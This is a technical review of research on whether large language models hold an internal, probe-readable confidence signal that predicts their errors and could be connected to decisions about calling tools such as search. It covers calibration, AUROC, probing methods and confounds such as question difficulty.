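# Whether large language models carry an internal confidence signal, and whether it can be connected to tool use

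## The claim that models register uncertainty but do not act on it

When a question lies outside a large language model's knowledge, the model often makes up an answer in the same confident tone it uses when it is right. Researchers call this hallucination. Many models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, but they skip the tool on questions they then get wrong and use it on questions they could have answered alone. One possible explanation for both faults is that there is information inside the network about how likely the model is to be right, but training has not connected that information to what the model writes.

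In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a February lecture for a general audience, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) suggested that there may be a neuron somewhere in the network that "lights up" when the model is uncertain, but that this neuron is "not currently wired up" to the model saying so. He asked Falcon 7B, a small and by then old model, who "Orson Kovats" is, a name that belongs to nobody well known. Over three tries, the model said he was a science fiction author, a character from a 1950s TV show and a former minor league baseball player. In his account, the training examples answer "who is" questions confidently and correctly, and the model copies the confident tone whether or not it has the facts.

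He proposed two remedies. Developers can add training examples that answer "I don't know" to questions the model itself gets wrong, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. Or they can give the model a search tool so that it looks up the answer instead of declining.

Karpathy acknowledged that he was presuming the neuron exists. His evidence was indirect. Training on a modest number of "I don't know" examples reduces hallucination a lot, which makes sense if the network already had an uncertainty signal that the new behaviour could use. The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the extra training might have created the signal, or the model might simply have learned to refuse questions about obscure people. The difference matters in practice because connecting the signal to a tool should take little work if it already exists.

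### Where the confident guessing comes from

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of this idea before the lecture, in a 2023 talk that the news site The Decoder wrote up. He pictured a trained model as holding a graph of facts from its original training text. Fine-tuning, the later training on example questions and answers, then teaches it how to use that graph. If the examples include "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to report facts it holds. If they ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph does not contain it, the model can learn to make up answers, even though the answer in the example is correct.

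Schulman also thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Examples could teach them phrases for expressing doubt. Reinforcement learning, in which models write their own answers and receive a score for each, could then teach them when to use those phrases. The plan also included retrieving and citing sources.

Yoav Goldberg (2023) made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The people who write the examples cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot avoid writing harmful ones. A scoring scheme avoids this problem because it can give correct answers a high score, abstention (declining to answer) a fairly low one, and errors a strongly negative one. Goldberg noted a practical problem: if a model never writes "I don't know", the scheme has no abstentions to reward. A reader raised a bigger problem in the comments,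 pointing out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism directly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. The first model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it guessed on unfamiliar test questions. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to questions that the original model tended to get wrong, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same share of "I don't know" replies, but these were assigned without regard to familiarity, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Refusals in the training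 data therefore do little good unless they are paired with questions the model tends to get wrong.

Their reinforcement learning runs gave the same result. With +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and −3 for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. That is the sensible policy, because a guess never scores less than abstaining and may score more. When abstaining earned 0, the model learned to abstain. That is also sensible when its chance p of being right is below 0.6, because answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is then negative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, similarly recommends that training after the first stage penalise errors more than "I don't know".

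Schulman's claim is often confused with a related one, that fine-tuning a model on new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data for Google's PaLM 2-S. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

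This is probably because new facts overwrite similar old ones, not because the model picked up a habit of guessing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had dropped 39 percentage points with the lifelike names and at most 4 with the random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have done the same damage in both cases. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Their result provides little evidence about guessing on questions it never could answer, which was Schulman's concern. On those questions, the experiments by Kang and colleagues still support him.

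### From hidden states to a tool call

Whether a signal can be present but "not wired up" depends on how these networks produce text. A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-4 has 100,277 possible ones. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and computes a new vector for every position. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model compares the final hidden state h with a stored vector u for each token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

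P(next token is i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Karpathy compares the draw to flipping a biased coin.

A tool call works the same way. Developers add special tokens to the vocabulary, for example one that opens a search query and one that closes it. The model writes the opening token, the query and then the closing token. When the surrounding program detects the closing token, it pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. In this design, the model starts a search whenever the opening token is sampled, without a separate module to make that decision.

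This gives the wiring metaphor a fairly literal meaning. Suppose uncertain questions shift the hidden states in a consistent direction. Uncertainty makes a search more likely if the stored vector for the search marker points partly in that direction, but if the vector is at right angles to it, the last hidden state can fully encode the uncertainty without affecting the search marker's score. This is a simplification, because the two directions could interact across the many layers of a real network, but it shows that the claim is at least coherent.

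To look for such a direction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden states, label each question by whether the model got it right, and fit weights w and a constant b in

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

so that s comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Then they check the probe on questions it has not seen. The language model itself does not change. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) is a typical case. Its probe takes the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, from all layers, before the model has written anything. From these it predicts tool necessity, meaning whether that particular model would fail that particular question without a tool.

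Most probes are linear, like the formula above, and not only for convenience. David Bau (2026), who studies the insides of neural networks, explained in a class that each neuron takes a weighted sum of other neurons' values, so the network could not use information that no weighted sum can extract. But a probe can find a weighted sum that no neuron in the network computes, so the network may not use the information a probe extracts.

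### Three kinds of confidence and two ways to grade them

A hidden-state probe measures an internal confidence signal, which is information in the model's hidden states about how likely it is to answer correctly. An early related measure is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Researchers trained a model to give this estimate through an added output.

Two other measures are more familiar. Output-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives its possible next tokens. It takes little compute, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model splits its probability between starting with "Canberra" and starting with "The capital is Canberra", neither gets a very high probability, though both are right. Verbal confidence is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is. Because that answer is also generated text, the tendencies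 that produce confident wrong answers can also produce confident wrong percentages. The three measures can differ for the same answer, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

Any of these scores can be good in one sense and bad in another. Say a model answers five questions, getting three right with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two wrong with scores of 0.96 and 0.95. In all six possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a right answer) above a random negative one (a wrong answer). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the scores in this example give a perfect 1.

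But the average score is 0.97 and the model was right only 60% of the time, so the scores are badly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored 0.70 are right 70% of the time. Conversely, a score of 0.60 on every question would be well calibrated over these five, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because right and wrong answers would get the same score.

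Papers usually report probe results as AUROC. The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reached 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, which means it ranks questions well, but AUROC does not determine the score at which to call the tool.

### When asking for help pays

That cutoff depends on what the help is worth. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers alone and is right with probability p, it earns p on average. If it consults a tool, it is right with probability a but pays a cost c, so it earns a − c. It should therefore consult when

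p < a − c

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p on its own and a = 0.80 after consulting a tool, and each search subtracts c = 0.10 of the value of a correct answer. Consulting the tool is then worthwhile only when p is below a − c = 0.70. It gains 0.10 at p = 0.60 but loses 0.05 at p = 0.75, even though the tool would still make the answer slightly more likely to be right. If wrong answers do harm, searching is worthwhile more often. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the cutoff rises to 0.75.

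The five questions above show why both grades matter. If the scores are taken at face value, the cutoff is 0.70 and the model never consults the tool, earning 0.60 per question. Consulting it every time earns 0.70. Raising the cutoff to 0.965 sends only the two wrong answers to the tool and earns 0.88. Good ranking was enough for this improvement only because labelled answers were available to set the cutoff.

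In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive a general form of the rule, in which a tool call is worthwhile only if the gain in reliability exceeds the added cost, c. They point out that if training ignores cost (c = 0), even a gain of 0.0001 justifies a call. A model that calls tools constantly may therefore be doing what its training rewarded, even if its internal estimate of what it knows is accurate.

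To apply the rule, a model needs an estimate of a as well as its confidence, and a varies from question to question and can fall below p. Zeng and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, a code interpreter for grade school maths problems. On problems that each model solved at least half the time unaided, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% when the tool was available.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes need (whether the model would fail alone) from utility (whether the tool improves the score). Utility cannot exceed need, because a tool cannot improve a perfect answer. Small classifiers on hidden states generally predicted need better than the models' own reports did, but similar classifiers for utility were unreliable. This is not very surprising, because the usefulness of a search depends on the search engine, and the hidden state before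 the call may contain very little information about it.

### What the evidence has to show

The claim that models register uncertainty but do not act on it combines several claims, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for all of them. Four tests distinguish these claims from one another.

The information must be readable, meaning that a probe or some other measurement can predict whether the model will be right on questions not used to fit it. This is the easiest test to run and has the most published results.

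A probe's reading counts as a signal about the model's own knowledge only if it predicts errors better than one could from the question alone. Questions about small villages are harder than questions about capitals for nearly every model, so a probe that has learned to recognize villages will predict errors quite well. A person who had read the questions but never seen the model could do the same.

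The model has to use the information, but a probe might pick up a by-product that later layers don't use. Researchers can test this by intervening, for example by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The supposed uncertainty direction at least has a causal effect on behaviour if steering along it makes the model hedge or abstain and adding a random vector of the same size does not.

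Finally, the signal has to raise the chance of a tool call on the right questions, those where the model would fail alone and the tool would help. This does not follow from the other three, because a model could use its uncertainty to choose softer wording and still search at random. Finding both the need for a tool and the upcoming call in the same hidden states is not enough either, since the two can be readable but point in different directions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe for whether the model needs a tool and a separate one for whether it is about to call one. The upcoming call is readable across most layers in nearly every model.

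The number of tool calls also doesn't show whether a model searches when it needs to. Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 decide when to search the web while describing people, places and other entities. It searched on 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as it scored without searching. A policy that chose with hindsight searched on 39% and scored 0.94. Some of that gap is luck, because the hindsight policy also gets to pick the better of two noisy attempts, and no signal available before the call could recover that part.

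## What classifiers can read from hidden states

Researchers were training models to predict their own errors years before Karpathy's lecture. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two estimates of confidence, called P(True) and P(IK), on four models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

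P(True) is computed after the model has answered a question. A second prompt repeats the question and the answer and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This method requires no training, but the estimates depend heavily on examples in the prompt. They were near 50% for most answers without examples and reasonably well calibrated with 20. On short questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

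P(IK) is estimated from the question alone, without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and trained the output to predict how often the model would be right. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones supplied 20 training examples marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The training adjusted the whole network along with the new output, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. Like Karpathy's evidence from refusal training, this result doesn't show whether the signal existed beforehand or the training created it.

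After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic. Its AUROC was lower for writing Python functions (0.687), grade school maths problems from GSM8K (0.624) and LAMBADA (0.606), where the model must supply the last word of a passage.

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. This shows in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gets 0.25. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained estimate had a Brier score of 0.194 despite its excellent ranking. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.928 to 0.987, but the Brier score fell to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained estimate was low for nearly every question,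 and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than a constant 50%.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only questions without added context. A system would need this behaviour to decide whether to search again after its first results.

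### Reading the signal before any answer exists

Much of the early work on frozen models, whose weights stay fixed, used hidden states from finished statements to predict whether the statements were true. This is late for deciding whether to search. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, instead used Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the last token of the question. A small non-linear classifier predicted hallucination with 84% accuracy on average across 15 kinds of task, with 96% for number conversion but only 74% for dialogue. When they asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it nearly always said yes. They labelled only responses on which three automatic quality measures agreed, so accuracy is probably lower on borderline responses.

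*InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) read the same model at the same position but combined all its layers. Its classifier correctly labeled 75% to 77% of trivia answers as right or wrong, against 60% for a classifier on the last layer alone and 45% for output probabilities. The 45% comes from treating every answer with a score above 0.5 as correct, and a badly calibrated score can do worse than chance on that test while still ranking answers well. The comparison therefore shows that the output probabilities were poorly calibrated, but it provides little evidence about whether they contain less information than the hidden states.

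Collecting labels is the expensive part of all this, because someone needs an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided it by training the probe to predict disagreement among the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model to check whether each answer implied the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

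H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

If a model answers a question ten times and every answer means "Paris", the entropy over meanings is 0. If five answers mean "Naples", three "Rome" and two "Berlin", it is 1.03. Kossen and colleagues labelled each question as high or low in entropy and trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict the label from a single hidden state. Repeated sampling is needed only for training, so the trained probe needs just one pass through the network.

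These probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 across models and datasets, and probes on the last question token did only slightly worse than probes on the end of the answer. Some of the highest values reflect a shortcut in the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Many of its questions are yes-or-no, which leaves little room for disagreement, so a probe can do well just by recognising that kind of question. Adding a passage that contained the answer gave a more convincing result. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimate also fell, although the probe was trained without passages.

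Semantic entropy probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions, and better on unfamiliar datasets. They did worse than sampling ten new answers to each question, which takes much more compute. Both methods can miss errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has picked up a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times and get an entropy of 0, even though a search would be valuable on that question.

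### A probing experiment step by step

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The experiment used 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

1. The model writes one program for each task, and unit tests label the program right or wrong. Here 178 programs passed and 266 failed.
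2. For each task, the researcher stores the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Di Cicco stored layers 29 to 36.
3. A random fifth of the tasks goes aside for testing. On the remaining 355 or so, the researcher rescales the 2,560 numbers to a common spread and compresses them into the directions along which they vary most.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the labels from these compressed vectors.
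5. The fitted probe scores the tasks set aside, and the researcher computes the AUROC. Di Cicco repeated the procedure over 50 random splits and averaged the results.

The fourth step fits the weights w and the constant b in the previous section's formula for the score s. With label y = 1 for a program that passed and 0 for one that failed, this means making the following quantity as small as possible over N training tasks:

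−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because with 355 points in 2,560 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always find weights that separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training tasks is therefore not evidence of a signal, so only the score on unseen tasks counts.

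Choosing the layer can also inflate the result. If a researcher tries eight layers and reports the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training data each time and got an AUROC of 0.881 on the unseen tasks.

Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the probe may partly be detecting prompt length. A classifier given only the length scored 0.657. Di Cicco then removed from every hidden-state dimension whatever a linear fit on length could explain, and the probe still scored 0.842, so it uses more than length. But length is a rough measure of difficulty, and a classifier given LiveCodeBench's own easy, medium and hard labels would have been a stronger baseline.

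A probe can be even simpler than a logistic regression. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states of questions that a model got right (μ₁) and of those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ as the direction. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, a new question gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

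Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0), and their midpoint is (2, 1). A question with hidden state (2.6, 4) is 0.6 past the midpoint in the direction of w, which puts it on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

On trivia questions, the hidden-state classifier reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 across six open models, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for verbal confidence. Training on 160 labelled questions worked fairly well, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of nearly 50,000. A classifier that saw only the question text did even better on trivia for five of the six models, but worse on most other datasets. When a model replied "I don't know", the question usually had one of the lowest scores.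 Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as Mistral 7B's claim that A. A. Milne was born in 1892, ten years late.

### Position and layer

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why researchers prefer to read hidden states at the last prompt token. The state there summarises the whole prompt, and in the final layer it is one step away from the scores for the first answer token. The model has not written anything yet, so its own words cannot influence the reading.

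Waiting does make the reading somewhat better. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, compared four positions in the responses of four open models. The classifiers were sets of decision trees, which can use non-linear patterns, and they read only the final layer. Klassert sampled ten programs per problem and kept all ten on the same side of the split, so a classifier could not score well by remembering a problem from training. On LiveCodeBench the AUROCs were:

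| Model | First token of response | First token of code | Last token of code | Last token of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.857 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.862 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.845 |

A classifier that reads the hidden state at the start scores 0.04 to 0.09 lower than one that reads it at the best position. That loss is reasonable for tool use, because the result is available before the model starts writing a wrong program.

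In Klassert's tests, classifiers that read several tokens did not reliably do better than those that read only one. Joining the hidden states of two tokens gave no consistent gain. A recurrent network, which reads the hidden states of the code in order, did worse than the best single-token classifier for all four models on LiveCodeBench, by 0.01 to 0.11. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark that relies heavily on software libraries, a version of the network that read only the ends of lines did slightly better than the best single-token classifier for three of the four models. The results were probably weak because neighbouring hidden states mostly repeat the same information, while the larger classifier has more ways to fit noise.

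The choice of layer is less settled. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers do poorly and that performance levels off around the middle of the network. Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers of Llama-2-7B, whereas in Di Cicco's experiment the last eight layers performed almost equally well. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers were generally better for short answers, but that the best layer for full sentences was more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often depends on grammar. The best layer for one model or task is therefore only a rough guide to the best layer for another.

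### Model size and task

The clearest evidence on model size is still from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who compared four models that differed mainly in size. The larger models transferred better from trivia to other tasks and gave better-calibrated estimates. Among the six models in *No Answer Needed*, the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, had the best trivia score at 0.826, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.804 and a 32-billion-parameter model only 0.735. The largest model's advantage was clearer on harder questions about Olympic medals, where it scored 0.770 and no other model scored above 0.680. Because the sample includes only one large model, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

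The choice of task matters more. The best single-token classifiers in Klassert's thesis scored 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, where programs are self-contained, but the same method scored only 0.64 to 0.73 on the instruction version of BigCodeBench. The prompts in that version are short and leave much unstated, so a program can fail because the model guessed wrong about what the tests expect. The model's hidden states may contain little information about whether that guess was wrong.

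Klassert's best F1 score was 0.96, for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench. F1 combines the share of "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct programs that the classifier finds. About 87% of Nemotron's usable programs were correct, so calling every program correct would already give an F1 of about 0.93. The AUROC of 0.89 is more informative because the high share of correct programs does not inflate it.

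The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions transferred poorly to maths, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, which is close to guessing. This doesn't mean that hidden states lack information about maths. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes directly on maths and programming questions and could predict the model's success rate before it wrote anything. The difficulty these probes measured differed from human judgments of difficulty and changed with how the model sampled its answers.

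### Hidden states against output probabilities

None of this shows that a probe justifies the extra work. A program that runs a model already gets the output probabilities, while a probe needs access to the hidden states and usually a set of labelled questions.

Multiple-choice questions are useful for comparing hidden states with output probabilities, because each option is a single letter and the model cannot split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Their baseline was the maximum output probability, which is the probability of the letter the model chose. They then added the hidden states at the answer token, so the difference shows how much the hidden states contribute beyond the baseline.

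On code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes with confidence scores from the same attempts. One of its models, DiffuCoder, is a diffusion model, which fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The AUROCs from both works are:

| Source | Task and model | Output probabilities | With hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |
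| Dakhmouche and colleagues | MMLU, SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | MMLU, Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State* | Code, DiffuCoder-7B | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State* | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.703 | 0.677 |

Only Qwen3-8B gains much from the hidden states, and its output probabilities were unusually poor. The hidden states brought it up to about the level that Llama reached with output probabilities alone. In the code rows, the probe doesn't use the output probabilities, and for Qwen2.5-Coder it does worse than they do. Dakhmouche and colleagues also built a more elaborate method that models how each layer follows from the one before. At its best, it improved on the plain hidden states by less than 0.001 for every model.

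Hidden states did better on open trivia questions. Dakhmouche and colleagues had each model write an answer and then judge it, as in P(True), and trained a probe on the activations during that judgment. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.90, beating the better of P(True) and semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. This suggests that the hidden states contain more information about the answer's correctness than the probability of the word "True" does. However, the comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because it was trained on labelled answers and the other two methods were not.

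The ranking of methods can also depend on whether their scores have been calibrated. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), hidden-state probes matched or beat output-based scores before any adjustment. After Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, the output-based scores generally had lower calibration error. This means that among answers with similar confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller. The linear probe still had the best Brier score.

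Those two results are compatible. In the five-question example from the previous section, a constant score of 0.60 has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.24 because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A slightly miscalibrated probe can still have the better Brier score if it separates right answers from wrong ones well.

Klassert's thesis reports the most favourable calibration result for hidden states. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe at the last token cut the Brier score by 59% compared with always predicting the model's average accuracy. The best of several published methods for correcting confidence scores after the fact cut it by 47%. But the dataset included responses that contained no program, and these may be easy to detect with a probe at the end of the response.

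Hidden states seem to help most when a model's output probabilities are poor, and they add little when those probabilities already rank answers well. For tool use, timing may matter more than a few hundredths of AUROC. The probability of a written answer is available only after the model has written it, whereas a probe on the last prompt token can give its estimate beforehand, when the model could still search instead of guessing.

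### The models behind these results

The largest frozen models in these experiments are Llama models with 70 billion parameters, from 2023 and 2024. The newest are the four in Klassert's thesis, all from the second half of 2025. These are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on them.

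The size trend from 2022 suggests that stronger models have a readable signal too, but extending it this far is a guess. Probes may also be harder to train on stronger models, because a model that solves nearly every task in a benchmark produces very few errors to learn from. Qwen3-4B produced plenty, failing 60% of Di Cicco's tasks at the first attempt. Strong models also tend to reason at length before they answer, so the last prompt token can be thousands of tokens away from the answer, and whether the answer is right may depend on steps the model has not yet taken.

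## What the classifiers may be detecting instead

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting the question's topic, its length or how famous the person in it is, rather than the model's confidence. All three are related to how often models go wrong. Researchers therefore try to rule out these explanations one at a time and measure how much of the probe's score remains.

### Predicting errors from the question text

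The most direct control is to predict correctness from the question text alone, without the model's hidden states. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) does this with sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. A classifier trained on sBERT's vectors for the questions predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B, a model about 350 times larger, would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The text-only classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also did well on trivia.

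Some of the classifiers' success comes from recognising the topic. In ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, LLaMA was nearly always right in some domains and nearly always wrong in others, so the domain alone is often enough to predict whether an answer is correct. Other datasets mix open questions with two-option ones, where a blind guess is right half the time, so the question format also helps predict correctness. Incomplete answer keys provide a third shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and such errors cluster by topic.

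Seo and colleagues then removed the shortcuts they could identify. They dropped two-option questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and split ParaRel so that no domain appeared in both training and testing. The AUROCs changed as follows:

| Dataset | Text only, before | Text only, after | Hidden states, before | Hidden states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
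| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The hidden-state scores fell a lot, so the original figures overstated what the probes could do. But the text-only scores fell further, so the probe's lead grew from 0.12 to 0.18 on HotpotQA and from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the part that comes from the model's own state. That is only a rough estimate, because some of the lead could still come from a person's fame, which LLaMA's hidden states probably encode but sBERT, a small model, may not.

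Length is easier to deal with, and removing its effect cost Di Cicco's code probe little.

### Separating difficulty from confidence

General difficulty is the hardest of these explanations to remove, because it is so close to what the probe is supposed to predict. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits AUROC into two parts. Each pair of a right and a wrong attempt can come from the same problem or from different ones. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

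AUROC = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one. A score that measures only difficulty gives 0.9 to every easy attempt and 0.1 to every hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. The score ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. With each tie counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90, although it contains no information about which attempts at either problem succeeded. Most experiments use one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero, so difficulty alone could produce any AUROC they report.

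This test suits probes applied to the answer or the reasoning. A probe on the last prompt token gives every attempt at a question the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is always 0.5. Such a probe can still serve as a search trigger, which has to choose between questions. But the trigger may not need hidden states at all if a difficulty estimate that takes little compute would be enough.

Pooling several benchmarks makes the problem worse. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) assigned every task the average difficulty of its benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting which systems would solve which tasks, although this estimate cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Even assigning all tasks the same difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some systems are better than others.

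*Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested probes within each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. It used three models, giving 15 groups with failure rates from 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe beat the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer in all 15, by 0.021 to 0.188, and its AUROC was nearly the same at every level. So the probe detects more than the differences between levels. However, problems within a level still vary in difficulty, and the model's judgement may be a weaker baseline than a classifier trained on the text.

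### Predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states

If a probe measures something private to a model, that model's hidden states should predict its errors better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, they labelled questions by whether Qwen got them right, then trained one probe on Qwen's hidden states and another on Llama's to predict those labels. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. For maths they had none, even over a text-embedding model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had similarly reported that Qwen and Llama predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well.

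Ashuach and colleagues argue that this test would hide a private signal if there were one. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that reads Llama's private signal about its own answers would also predict Qwen's errors fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues still trained the probes on all questions, but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

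On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now had an advantage in all nine comparisons. The advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliable between 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and grew from there. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from the model looking up a stored fact. There was still no advantage on maths, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem itself.

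The factual advantage is real but small. In a rerun that added a 32-billion-parameter model as a rival, it was 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that those models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Questions on which similar models disagree are bound to be hard to predict, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary performance. But they do suggest that another model, or a good text classifier, could supply most of the information that makes a probe useful before the model answers.

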